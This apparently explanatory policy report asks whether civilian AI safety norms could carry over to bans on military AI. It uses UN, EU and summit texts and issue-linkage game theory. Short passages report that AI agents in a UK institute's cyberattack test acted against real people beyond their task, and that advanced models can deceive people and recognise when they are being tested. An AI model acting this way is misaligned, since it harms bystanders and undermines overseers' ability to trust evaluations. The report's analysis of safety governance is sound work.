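# Whether agreement on civilian AI safety can support bans on military uses of AI

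## What are civilian AI safety norms, and which military uses might be banned?

Civilian AI safety norms are shared expectations about how companies and governments test, report on, oversee and release AI outside the armed forces. Some are legally binding and others are voluntary. They have multiplied since 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and they now include European Union rules for the most advanced models, national testing institutes and a scientific panel at the United Nations. By contrast, states have discussed for more than a decade how to deal with weapons that choose their own targets, but they have not produced a binding rule on them.

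AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) judge that many and perhaps most peaceful applications could be used for harm. This raises the possibility of carry-over, in which agreement on civilian AI makes restraint on military AI more likely.

### What the civilian norms ask for

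Testing before release means that a developer checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. One example is in the EU's Code of Practice for General-purpose AI Models, a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report before putting one of its most advanced models on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report sets out the risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did to reduce them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists four dangers that developers check for by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattack; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. By January 2026 most large Western developers had signed the code, though Meta had refused and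 no Chinese company had joined.

A company can decline to follow the code, but it must still comply with the law behind it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways, and that from August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter could indicate the practices that will shape expectations of advanced AI worldwide. In that sense, the code is a norm as well as European regulation.

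Incident reporting requires whoever runs an AI system to tell others when it goes wrong. Under the EU rules, a developer has two days to report that its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Public bodies also report failures. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyberattack tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its fixes, which include tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a new review of how staff design the tests. Most testing resumed around the start of October.

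In an outside evaluation, someone other than the developer tests the model. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports an evaluation in which models tried to break into a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

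Evaluations like this depend on the companies' permission. The institute has no legal power to make them hand over their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The US government can also interfere. The Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to share new models with the British before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

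Scientific assessment is the least demanding of these norms. Experts gather evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause, so that governments argue from the same facts. In early 2026, the General Assembly appointed 40 members from across the world to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel will report on opportunities, risks and impacts without telling states what to do, and its mandate covers only non-military uses.

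Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, includes several of these expectations. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the UK, signed it, as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China did not. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, shared findings and early warning of serious incidents. The text is loosely worded, with developers supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

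### The contested military uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, an operator might send a small drone carrying explosives over a stretch of road. Software compares the camera's picture with patterns it learned in training, selects a vehicle or a person, and steers the drone into it. The operator chose the area and the kind of target, but doesn't know whom or what the drone will hit, or when.

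States disagree even about the definition, because its wording determines which weapons a rule would cover. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 a few states insisted on the word "lethal", while most wanted to drop it, some of them warning that it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. They also report that some states wanted to count only weapons that also identify possible targets for themselves, so that guided missiles would stay outside the talks. Underlying these technical disputes is a simpler disagreement about how many of their own weapons states are willing to negotiate over.

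Human control, the requirement that a person makes or can stop the decision to use force, is the harder problem. By 2025 most states in the talks had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal standing. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already implies such control. The United States considers it useful guidance on how to obey that law, not a duty in itself.

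Another possible ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2024 for a prohibition on these weapons, as well as on autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and those that cannot comply with humanitarian law. New Zealand and Pakistan were among the states that wanted autonomous weapons to attack only objects, and only where no civilians are present. Germany, Israel and the UK opposed such categorical limits, arguing that compliance with the law depends on the context. On their view, one rule would be too blunt to cover both a drone over an isolated trench and the same drone over a market town.

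How common these weapons already are depends on which systems are counted. Activists at the November 2026 talks told reporters that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) find that AI-powered weapon systems are deployed around the world, but their wider category includes software that only advises on the use of lethal force.

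Such advisory software is called a decision-support system. It suggests targets, plans or assessments to a human who formally decides. For example, it might analyse drone video, intercepted calls and informants' reports, then rank possible targets for an officer to approve. Palayer and Bruun link growing concern about these systems to reported uses in Ukraine and Gaza, and cite The Guardian's 2024 report that Israel had used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. Governments that favour the technology expect it to speed up work, improve precision and make fewer errors than humans.

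The officer's approval may become a formality if the software produces targets faster than anyone can check them, or if staff learn to trust it too readily. But because a person still signs off, the system does not count as an autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would not cover it. To close this gap, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that relies on machine learning with AI-specific risks and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it.

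Nuclear command is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. In 2025 Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, and not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. Such a promise would plainly rule out a computer that launches missiles by itself. It is much less clear whether it would cover software that reads radar signals, estimates whether an attack is under way and recommends a response to a president who has only minutes to decide. This is the same problem as that of the officer and the target list, but with far higher stakes.

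One civilian advance can serve all three uses. An engineer can take a model that recognises vehicles for self-driving cars, train it further on pictures of tanks, shrink it to fit a small chip and put it in a drone. The same model can search hours of surveillance video to suggest targets, or analyse satellite images of a rival's missile bases for a nuclear warning system. Language models that summarise office documents can also summarise intelligence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite systems such as Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's openly released Llama model that the company Scale AI has demonstrated for command and targeting, and ChatBIT, a command tool from China's People's Liberation Army. They call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small", and note that researchers often don't know that their work may shape combat.

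Banning the underlying technology is hard because carmakers and hospitals rely on the same models as armed forces. Many states have told the UN that rules should address how armed forces use AI rather than the technology itself.

### Bans, restrictions and milder measures

A ban forbids a weapon or a use outright, while a restriction permits it under conditions. A use-specific limit covers only one application of a technology, though it can be as strict as a ban within that application. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as advance notice or a hotline, that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other but doesn't limit either side's forces. The table shows how each would apply to a drone that picks its own human targets.

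| Measure | What it would require | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No state builds, keeps or uses the drone | Drones that a person directs onto each target |
| Restriction | States use it only under set conditions, for example away from civilians, for a limited time and with an operator who can call it off | Attacks on people whom the software selects, within those conditions |
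| Use-specific limit | States keep it out of one activity, for example policing | Its use in war |
| Confidence-building measure | States announce exercises with it and keep a hotline open in case one strays over a border | Every use |

The leading proposal for autonomous weapons, which diplomats call the two-tiered approach, would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and set limits and requirements for the rest. A state could support this and still want to keep the drone in the table, arguing that a careful commander can use it lawfully. Guterres's version would prohibit the drone because it targets people. Two governments that both say they favour a ban may therefore want to ban quite different weapons.

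### Where states negotiate

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and a majority can pass a resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty with 128 parties, whose experts have met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. It can produce binding rules, but it decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its November 2026 conference extended the talks by two years without committing to binding rules.

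The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023, cover military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. They produce voluntary texts, such as the list of 20 actions that 63 countries adopted in Seoul in 2024.

Civilian AI is discussed in separate meetings from military AI. Boulanin and colleagues describe the discussion as split by the limits and priorities of the institutions that host it. Civilian safety norms have to carry over from one set of meetings to the other to support bans on military uses.

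### Three ways agreement might carry over

One way civilian agreement could support a military ban is through bargaining. Political scientists call it issue linkage when negotiators make agreement or compliance on one issue depend on another. A government with advanced testing laboratories might offer other states access to them in return for support for a ban on drones that hunt people. This can work only if the other states want the civilian benefit more than the weapon. If such bargaining happens, we should see offers that join the two subjects, or a state refusing to sign a civilian agreement until it gets a concession on weapons.

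Trust and habit can develop without such a deal. Officials and scientists learn whether their counterparts keep their word when they compare test results, and when they admit to failures as the British institute did in August 2026. They already have opportunities to do this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like the British one, and the signatories of the Paris declaration want to strengthen cooperation through the international network that links such bodies. But trust between people who test chatbots is of little use in weapons negotiations in Geneva unless it extends to the diplomats and defence ministries that conduct them.

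Rules and technical methods that apply to both civilian and military AI could carry over even between states that distrust each other. A model trained to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and a test that exposes this fault works equally well on a car and on a drone. The CCW's experts have already discussed rigorous testing, user training and ways to detect bias in weapon systems, though they disagree about whether such measures should be binding. But a test can only show whether a drone hits the targets its makers intended, not whether a machine should choose a person to kill, and a drone that passes may look more acceptable than an untested one. Shared methods therefore lead more naturally to restrictions than to a ban.

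## Do civilian AI agreements apply to armed forces?

Most civilian AI agreements do not apply to armed forces. Some exclude military uses in a scope clause, which sets out the uses an agreement covers, while others don't mention them. A government that doesn't want to discuss its weapons can cite this exclusion, but it has a weaker excuse if the agreement doesn't mention military uses.

### How the UN separated civilian from military AI

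The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, contains the clearest exclusion of military AI. It set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The preamble limits both the resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain.

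The Dialogue's agenda includes "robust human oversight" of AI systems, but delegates can discuss this only for civilian uses, such as medical diagnosis. They cannot discuss whether a soldier should be able to overrule a targeting program.

Negotiators tightened the non-military limit during drafting. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a zero draft in March 2025 and four revisions between May and July. In its second revision, dated 4 June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the panel and the dialogue. A panel member could therefore have argued that the panel itself was free to study drones.

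In the third revision, issued on 24 June, the limit covered only the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* calls this a clarification. A scientist could still have argued that the panel was free to study military AI, because the limit didn't mention the panel's work. The fourth revision, issued on 17 July, ruled this out by extending the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. Negotiators went on to a fifth revision, according to the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), but the clause the Assembly adopted on 26 August matches the fourth almost word for word.

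It isn't clear which government asked for the change. Two speakers comment on the text in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a United Nations press summary of the meeting that adopted the resolution. Iraq, for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and pressed for help in building AI capacity. Denmark, for the European Union, praised the panel's scientific independence. Neither mentions military AI in the summary.

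In March 2024, the UN General Assembly had already defined safe, secure and trustworthy AI as covering only non-military systems, in resolution 78/265, which the United States had proposed. By the following year, such a limit was normal in UN texts on civilian AI. In the summer of 2025, negotiators added a limit on what two standing bodies could work on.

Even so, the panel's findings can be useful to armed forces. The clause depends on what an AI system is for, but the panel studies abilities that stay the same whatever the use. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the first Dialogue in July 2026 that advanced models had shown they could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. A defence ministry that builds a planning tool on such a model has the same problem as a bank that builds on it, whether or not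 the panel is allowed to point this out.

The Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Before then, the chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on priorities for AI governance. A state that wanted the panel to examine military AI could raise this in those consultations, though it would be asking others to give up a limit they strengthened twice in two months.

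### The opposite clause in the military resolutions

The UN General Assembly had already separated civilian and military AI. It passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it took up military uses in 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Until then, states had discussed military AI in smaller groups outside the UN. Resolution 79/239, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies to military AI and encourages states to exchange views on using it responsibly, but it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

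The military resolution nevertheless borrows heavily from civilian language. It describes responsible military AI as "safe, secure and trustworthy", the same three words the Assembly had used for civilian AI nine months earlier. It also lists the same stages in a system's life, from design and testing through sale and use to decommissioning. Diplomats evidently found the civilian wording reusable, but the wording they reused only describes AI and does not prohibit any use of it.

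The shared list also shows a difficulty with separating civilian from military AI. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for office work, and an army later adapts it to rank targets. The civilian resolution covers the model's training but excludes military purposes. The military resolution covers the development of AI "applied in the military domain", but the company had no military customer when it trained the model. It is unclear which resolution would cover a fault that arose in training and caused harm in battle.

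In Resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly also separated lethal autonomous weapons from other military AI. It asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", leaving those weapons to the experts who meet under the CCW. Although the resolution calls for the two discussions to complement each other, a civilian norm would have to be extended twice at the UN to support a ban on autonomous weapons, from civilian to military AI and from military AI in general to weapons in particular.

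The Assembly's second resolution on military AI, 80/58 of December 2025, covered only the military domain. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), a policy brief from the NPSGlobal Foundation, notes that the resolution has the same broad list of stages, including procurement. The resolution also set up informal exchanges between states, which UNODA organised in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

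Less than three weeks later, governments met in the same city for the first Global Dialogue on civilian AI. They could have sent the same officials to both meetings, and some of the same facts about testing and human oversight would have been relevant at each.

### European law and the product with two customers

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

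The word "exclusively" is very important for dual-use products, such as software that finds people in drone video. An army could use this software to find enemy soldiers, and a mountain rescue service could use it to find lost hikers. The recital allows for several combinations of military and civilian use.

| What happens to the software | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company makes it only for armed forces | No |
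| A company sells it to an army and to a rescue service | Yes, to the product, but not to the army's use of it |
| An army buys a version made for rescuers and adapts it | Not to the army's use of it |
| Police borrow the army's version to look for a suspect | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |

Where the Act applies, the company's duties depend on how risky the civilian use is. Some uses require careful testing, record-keeping and a design that lets a person intervene. An army that buys the same product gets those features too, even though EU law doesn't require them for war. But a company can avoid the duties by making a separate version only for armed forces, and has reason to if compliance is expensive.

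The Act's rules for general-purpose models may also cover models that armed forces use. The military exemption in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas the duties for general-purpose models fall on whoever puts the model on the European market. A developer that sells one model to law firms and defence ministries must therefore assess it for serious risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. Those assessments would not show whether a weapon built on the model would mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle.

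Article 3 of the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes national defence altogether. The convention's explanatory report traces the wording to the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which left defence out of its work, so the drafters did not invent this exclusion for AI.

The same article instead lets governments choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers a dual-use system to the extent that people use it for other purposes. If an intelligence agency and a welfare office use the same program to analyse people's records, the convention covers the welfare office's use, but the government may choose not to apply it to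 the agency's.

Both European texts apply to civilian uses of a technology, even if armed forces use the same technology. Neither text gives soldiers, or civilians near a battlefield, a right to complain that a military AI system violated it.

### What the summit declarations leave out

The declarations from AI safety summits have no comparable exemptions. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China joined, is about the serious harm that the most capable AI models might cause through misuse or loss of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It doesn't mention armed forces or weapons.

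The Paris declaration of November 2026 follows the same pattern. France published it as a call, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text on Government.nl has no scope clause and does not mention military use. The closest it comes is a promise to work on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It also cites a September 2026 Security Council meeting on AI as part of the groundwork, so its drafters must have known that AI affects international security.

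The Paris declaration doesn't mention military use, so whether it applies to armed forces is open to argument. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including models they use internally, and acknowledge the danger of someone removing a model's safeguards. The text doesn't exempt models used by armed forces. If a defence ministry asked a company to remove the safeguards that stop its model from helping to plan attacks, the company could reply that it acknowledged this risk in the declaration. The ministry could answer that the declaration is about misuse, and that lawful defence is not misuse. The text doesn't settle this disagreement, and no court will rule on it because the declaration is voluntary.

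The number of signatories has grown quickly. Two weeks after the signing, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He argued that companies should have to accept the voluntary text's principles before they can enter a market. A defence ministry that negotiates its own contracts might not apply this condition.

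Macron was speaking by video to the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments at the summit to begin work on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. None of these reported requests concerns armed forces.

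In Bridgetown, Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons and called it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. It is much easier for a leader to raise the subject of weapons at a civilian meeting than to get it into a text that other governments have to sign.

### Should armed forces stay outside?

The best argument for excluding military AI is that it makes agreement possible. Governments that would never let foreign experts examine their targeting software may agree to help them examine chatbots. Two UN General Assembly resolutions fit this explanation. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on civilian AI, without a vote in August 2025. A little over three months later it adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN lists Russia, Israel and the United States among the five that voted against it.

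This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the scope clause produced the consensus. The military resolution also set up new meetings, which a government might oppose for reasons of cost or principle. Excluding military AI may have helped create the scientific panel, but it didn't secure lasting American support for the civilian bodies. The United Nations reports that in 2026 the US delegate cited sovereignty in registering a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", and asked for a recorded vote.

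Excluding military uses from civilian agreements also lets the five governments that opposed resolution 80/58 argue about military AI without stopping work on safer medical software. If one body handled both, a dispute over drones could delay a report on hospital errors. Those who want civilian safety norms to spread quickly therefore have reason to accept the separation, even if they also want to restrict weapons.

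The case against starts from how armed forces obtain AI. Argüello points out that most states will buy or license advanced military systems rather than develop them, and will depend on private companies for data, models, computing power, cloud services and skilled staff. A state that thinks it is acquiring a capability may, in Argüello's words, be "importing dependency". For example, a small country might buy a program for analysing drone video without knowing which commercial model it contains, where the supplier stores the footage, or whether the supplier can alter the program remotely.

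Civilian agreements contain principles such as transparency, risk management and accountability, which would help a government buying military AI. Argüello finds that these agreements don't fully deal with the operational, procurement and security problems of military AI, while the talks on autonomous weapons cover a narrower set of questions, so neither fully meets the buyer's needs. She proposes practical aids such as model contract clauses, checklists for assessing suppliers and templates for reporting incidents, which a government could use without disclosing sensitive military information.

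Some of what Argüello proposes closely resembles what governments want for civilian AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that a country buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this should be "a condition of the sale". Argüello similarly wants a state that buys military AI to check whether it can suspend or end its relationship with the supplier. A tax office and an air force could use much the same contract clause. The scope clauses don't prevent this kind of borrowing, because purchasing departments can do it without an international agreement.

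But this kind of borrowing would only make armed forces more careful about the AI they buy. Deleting the scope clauses would not bring a ban much closer either, because shared tests lead more naturally to restrictions than to bans. Deleting them might also cause some members to leave the civilian agreements.

Guterres has argued that civilian and military AI should be addressed together. According to an account carried by Global Issues, he called for worldwide controls at the Global Dialogue in July 2026, whose mandate excludes military AI, as chips designed for civilian use moved to the battlefield. The account also describes "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield, a much broader claim than that of activists, who described a few cases in November.

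He was more direct at the Security Council on 24 November, the day after the Bridgetown summit. "The line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and he warned that this raised questions about who is accountable. He said that algorithms were reportedly shaping decisions from intelligence gathering to target selection, and that armed groups as well as states could obtain such tools. He insisted that humans must keep control over the use of force.

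In the same speech he urged governments to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to build cooperation, although neither may deal with the military uses he had just described. He also called for the framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. These would be separate agreements, and in Xinhua's account he did not make either depend on the other, so a government could join the framework and still refuse to negotiate about its weapons.

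## How could agreement on one issue help produce agreement on another?

Governments could link a treaty on autonomous weapons to the framework on AI risks that Guterres wants. They could negotiate the two as one package (negotiation linkage) or agree to answer a breach of one by withdrawing cooperation on the other (enforcement linkage). Either method can produce agreements that governments would not reach on one subject alone, but it can also wreck an agreement that would have survived by itself.

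### Bargaining over two issues as one package

In the 1970s, most of the issue linkages that attracted publicity were attempts by states to use their power on one issue to get their way on another. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) drew attention to linkages that benefit everyone involved. It applied the economics of exchange, in which both parties gain by giving up what they value less for what they value more. The best-known example in arms control is the nuclear bargain, in which states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

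An invented example shows how this could work for AI. State A wants to ban drones that hunt people, and state B, which makes them, does not. B wants A's laboratories to test its civilian models, but A would have to use staff time and reveal some of its own secrets to do this. The numbers below are each government's gain or loss compared with having no agreement.

| Agreement | State A | State B | Outcome |
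|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | +4 | −2 | B refuses |
| Civilian deal alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +1 | Both accept |

A could also pay B to accept the ban. But governments seldom settle disputes with cash, as Conconi (2001) notes in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, so they offer concessions on other issues. A government may have good reason to discuss an issue on which it can only lose, because it can ask for a concession on another issue in return.

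The order of the talks matters too. If A agrees to the civilian deal first, hoping that B will return the favour, B has what it wanted and A has nothing left to offer for the ban. States that care most about banning autonomous weapons should therefore want to negotiate the two together. In practice, the weapons talks are separate, and the diplomats in them have no civilian concessions to trade. The mandate of the CCW's experts for 2024–26, quoted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, covers elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and other measures on the same subject.

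*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) shows that adding an issue doesn't always help. It can create or widen the range of deals that both sides would accept, as in the table, but it can also shrink or eliminate that range. Sometimes it only lets the stronger side take more. Sebenius also notes that complexity and unforeseen connections between issues can upset a negotiator's calculations.

Negotiators also have to decide what counts as one issue. Ernst Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that the answer changes with what governments know and want. For example, diplomats now treat self-driving cars and armed drones as separate subjects. If engineers showed that the same fault causes both to misclassify a child as an object, governments might start to see unreliable machine vision as one problem and negotiate about it.

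Haas thought less of packages that lack this shared understanding. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes his view that the UN's negotiations on the oceans were "premature" packaging. In his account, weak states had put the package together as a bargaining strategy, and its subjects had little in common beyond being on or under water. The post calls this "really wrong". It is at least debatable whether governments could have dealt with shipping, fishing and drilling in separate treaties, since all three compete for the same stretches of sea. People could have the same argument about whether AI is one technology that needs common rules or a label for many unrelated products.

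Most international agreements deal with one subject, even though much of the theory favours linking subjects. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation that reviews this literature, reports several explanations. One is that linking multiplies the options negotiators have to compare. If each of two agreements could take four forms, separate teams would compare four options each, but a joint team would have to compare sixteen. Specialists also know little about each other's subjects, and few people understand both chatbot testing and the laws of war. Another explanation is that a state can't leave only the half of a package it dislikes, so a government that fears it may one day need autonomous weapons might refuse a package whose civilian half it would gladly sign.

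### Using a civilian deal as leverage

In the first example, A disliked the civilian deal and could demand something from B in return for accepting it. But many civilian safety norms benefit every government. All of them gain, for example, from early warning that a model can help someone make a bioweapon. Suppose the civilian deal is worth +2 to each state, while the ban is worth +4 to A and −1 to B. A announces that it will sign the civilian deal only if B accepts the ban.

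The package would give B +1, which is better than nothing. But if B refuses the ban and A signs the civilian deal anyway, B gets +2. A will be tempted to sign, because it would also lose 2 by carrying out its threat. B therefore has good reason to doubt the threat, and A gains little leverage from a deal that it wants as much as B does. A would do better to offer something extra. A gains 4 from the ban and B loses only 1, so both would be better off if A added a concession that gives B more than 1 and takes less than 4 from A.

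If B would lose 6 from the ban, the package leaves it 4 worse off, and B refuses it even if it believes the threat. If A then carries out the threat, each state loses the 2 it would have gained from the civilian deal. An extra concession is unlikely to help, because B would have to gain more than 6 from it and A would have to lose less than 4. A country that depends on its drones in a war might well consider a ban this harmful.

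Powerful states have sometimes made this kind of pressure work. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how, between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking the limits to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Nixon already held what Japan wanted and could threaten to keep it. By contrast, a government that carried out a threat to stay out of a civilian safety agreement would lose some of its own protection.

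Nixon resisted using the same tactic with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles also competed with American ones. Musgrave explains this by arguing that a president takes part in both domestic and foreign negotiations and can decide which issues to link. He concludes that the power to keep issues separate may matter more than the power to link them. This is a problem for the hope that testing institutes will negotiate a deal on weapons. Their officials can exchange results with foreign colleagues, but only a president or prime minister can overrule a defence ministry that wants its drones excluded from the deal.

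### Punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing from another

Governments may sign both agreements and still break them. Researchers often study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to keep a rule or break it. Each player does best in the short run by breaking the rule while the other keeps it, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it.

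The result depends mainly on three payoffs. T is the temptation, which a state gets in the round when it breaks the rule and the other keeps it. R is the reward when both keep it, and P is what each gets when both break it. The discount factor, δ, measures patience: at 0.6, a gain in the next round is worth 60% of the same gain now. Suppose that after any breach, both states stop cooperating for good. Keeping the rule is then worth R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it yields T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Setting the first at least as high as the second and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

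δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In this example, each rule has R = 3 and P = 0, but cheating is much more tempting on the military rule. If the states link the rules, a breach of either one ends cooperation on both, so a state that decides to cheat may as well cheat on both at once.

| Rule | Reward each round (R) | Temptation (T) | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, alone | 3 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
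| Military, alone | 3 | 9 | 6/9, about 0.67 |
| Both, linked | 6 | 13 | 7/13, about 0.54 |

At a discount factor of 0.6, keeping either rule for good is worth 3/0.4, or 7.5. Breaking the civilian rule is worth 4 and breaking the military rule is worth 9, so only the civilian rule survives on its own. If the states link the two rules, both survive, because keeping both is worth 15 and breaking both is worth 13.

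*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) calls the spare 3.5 "slack enforcing power", which is the loss from punishment minus the gain from cheating. Linking two issues lets governments use the slack from one to enforce agreement on another that lacks it. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) extends the idea to domestic politics, where a broken promise at home can end cooperation abroad and vice versa. For example, a government that broke an agreement on weapons might also lose the help of its own AI companies.

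Linking two rules can also destroy one that would have survived alone. At a discount factor of 0.5, keeping each rule is worth 6, while breaking the civilian rule is worth 4 and breaking the military rule is worth 9. Separately, the civilian rule survives and the military rule fails. Linked, both fail, because keeping them is worth 12 and breaking them is worth 13. The same can happen with more patient states if the military temptation grows. At a discount factor of 0.6, keeping both rules is worth 15, but a war that raised the value of breaking the military rule from 9 to 12 would make breaking both worth 16. If a rule on hospital software were tied to one on weapons, the war would then put the hospital rule at risk too, when relations were at their worst.

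Governments that foresee this can leave the issues separate, so in Spagnolo's model a rule against linkage only makes states worse off, by removing an option they needn't use. He finds an important exception when a state gains more from cheating on two issues at once than from cheating on each separately. Governments can guard against this by giving the issues to independent agencies that won't cheat together, and linkage can harm cooperation if it prevents this separation. Civilian testing and military AI could be such a case, because a state that hides what its models can do may also find it easier to hide a weapon built on them. A testing institute that acts independently of the defence ministry might then protect the civilian rule better than linking the two issues would.

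Patience can also make agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that the longer they expect an agreement to last, the more they gain from holding out for better terms. A permanent ban on autonomous weapons would determine for decades which states may keep which systems, so a patient government has reason to argue over every definition, even if it would comply with the ban after signing.

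### Compulsory packages

Some advocates might want to go further and make civilian cooperation conditional on accepting military limits. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish linkage, which states choose, from a tie-in, which forbids them to make an agreement on one issue alone. They model countries that can form separate trade and environmental agreements with different partners, and test whether a worldwide agreement on both would survive, meaning that no country or group of countries could do better by leaving.

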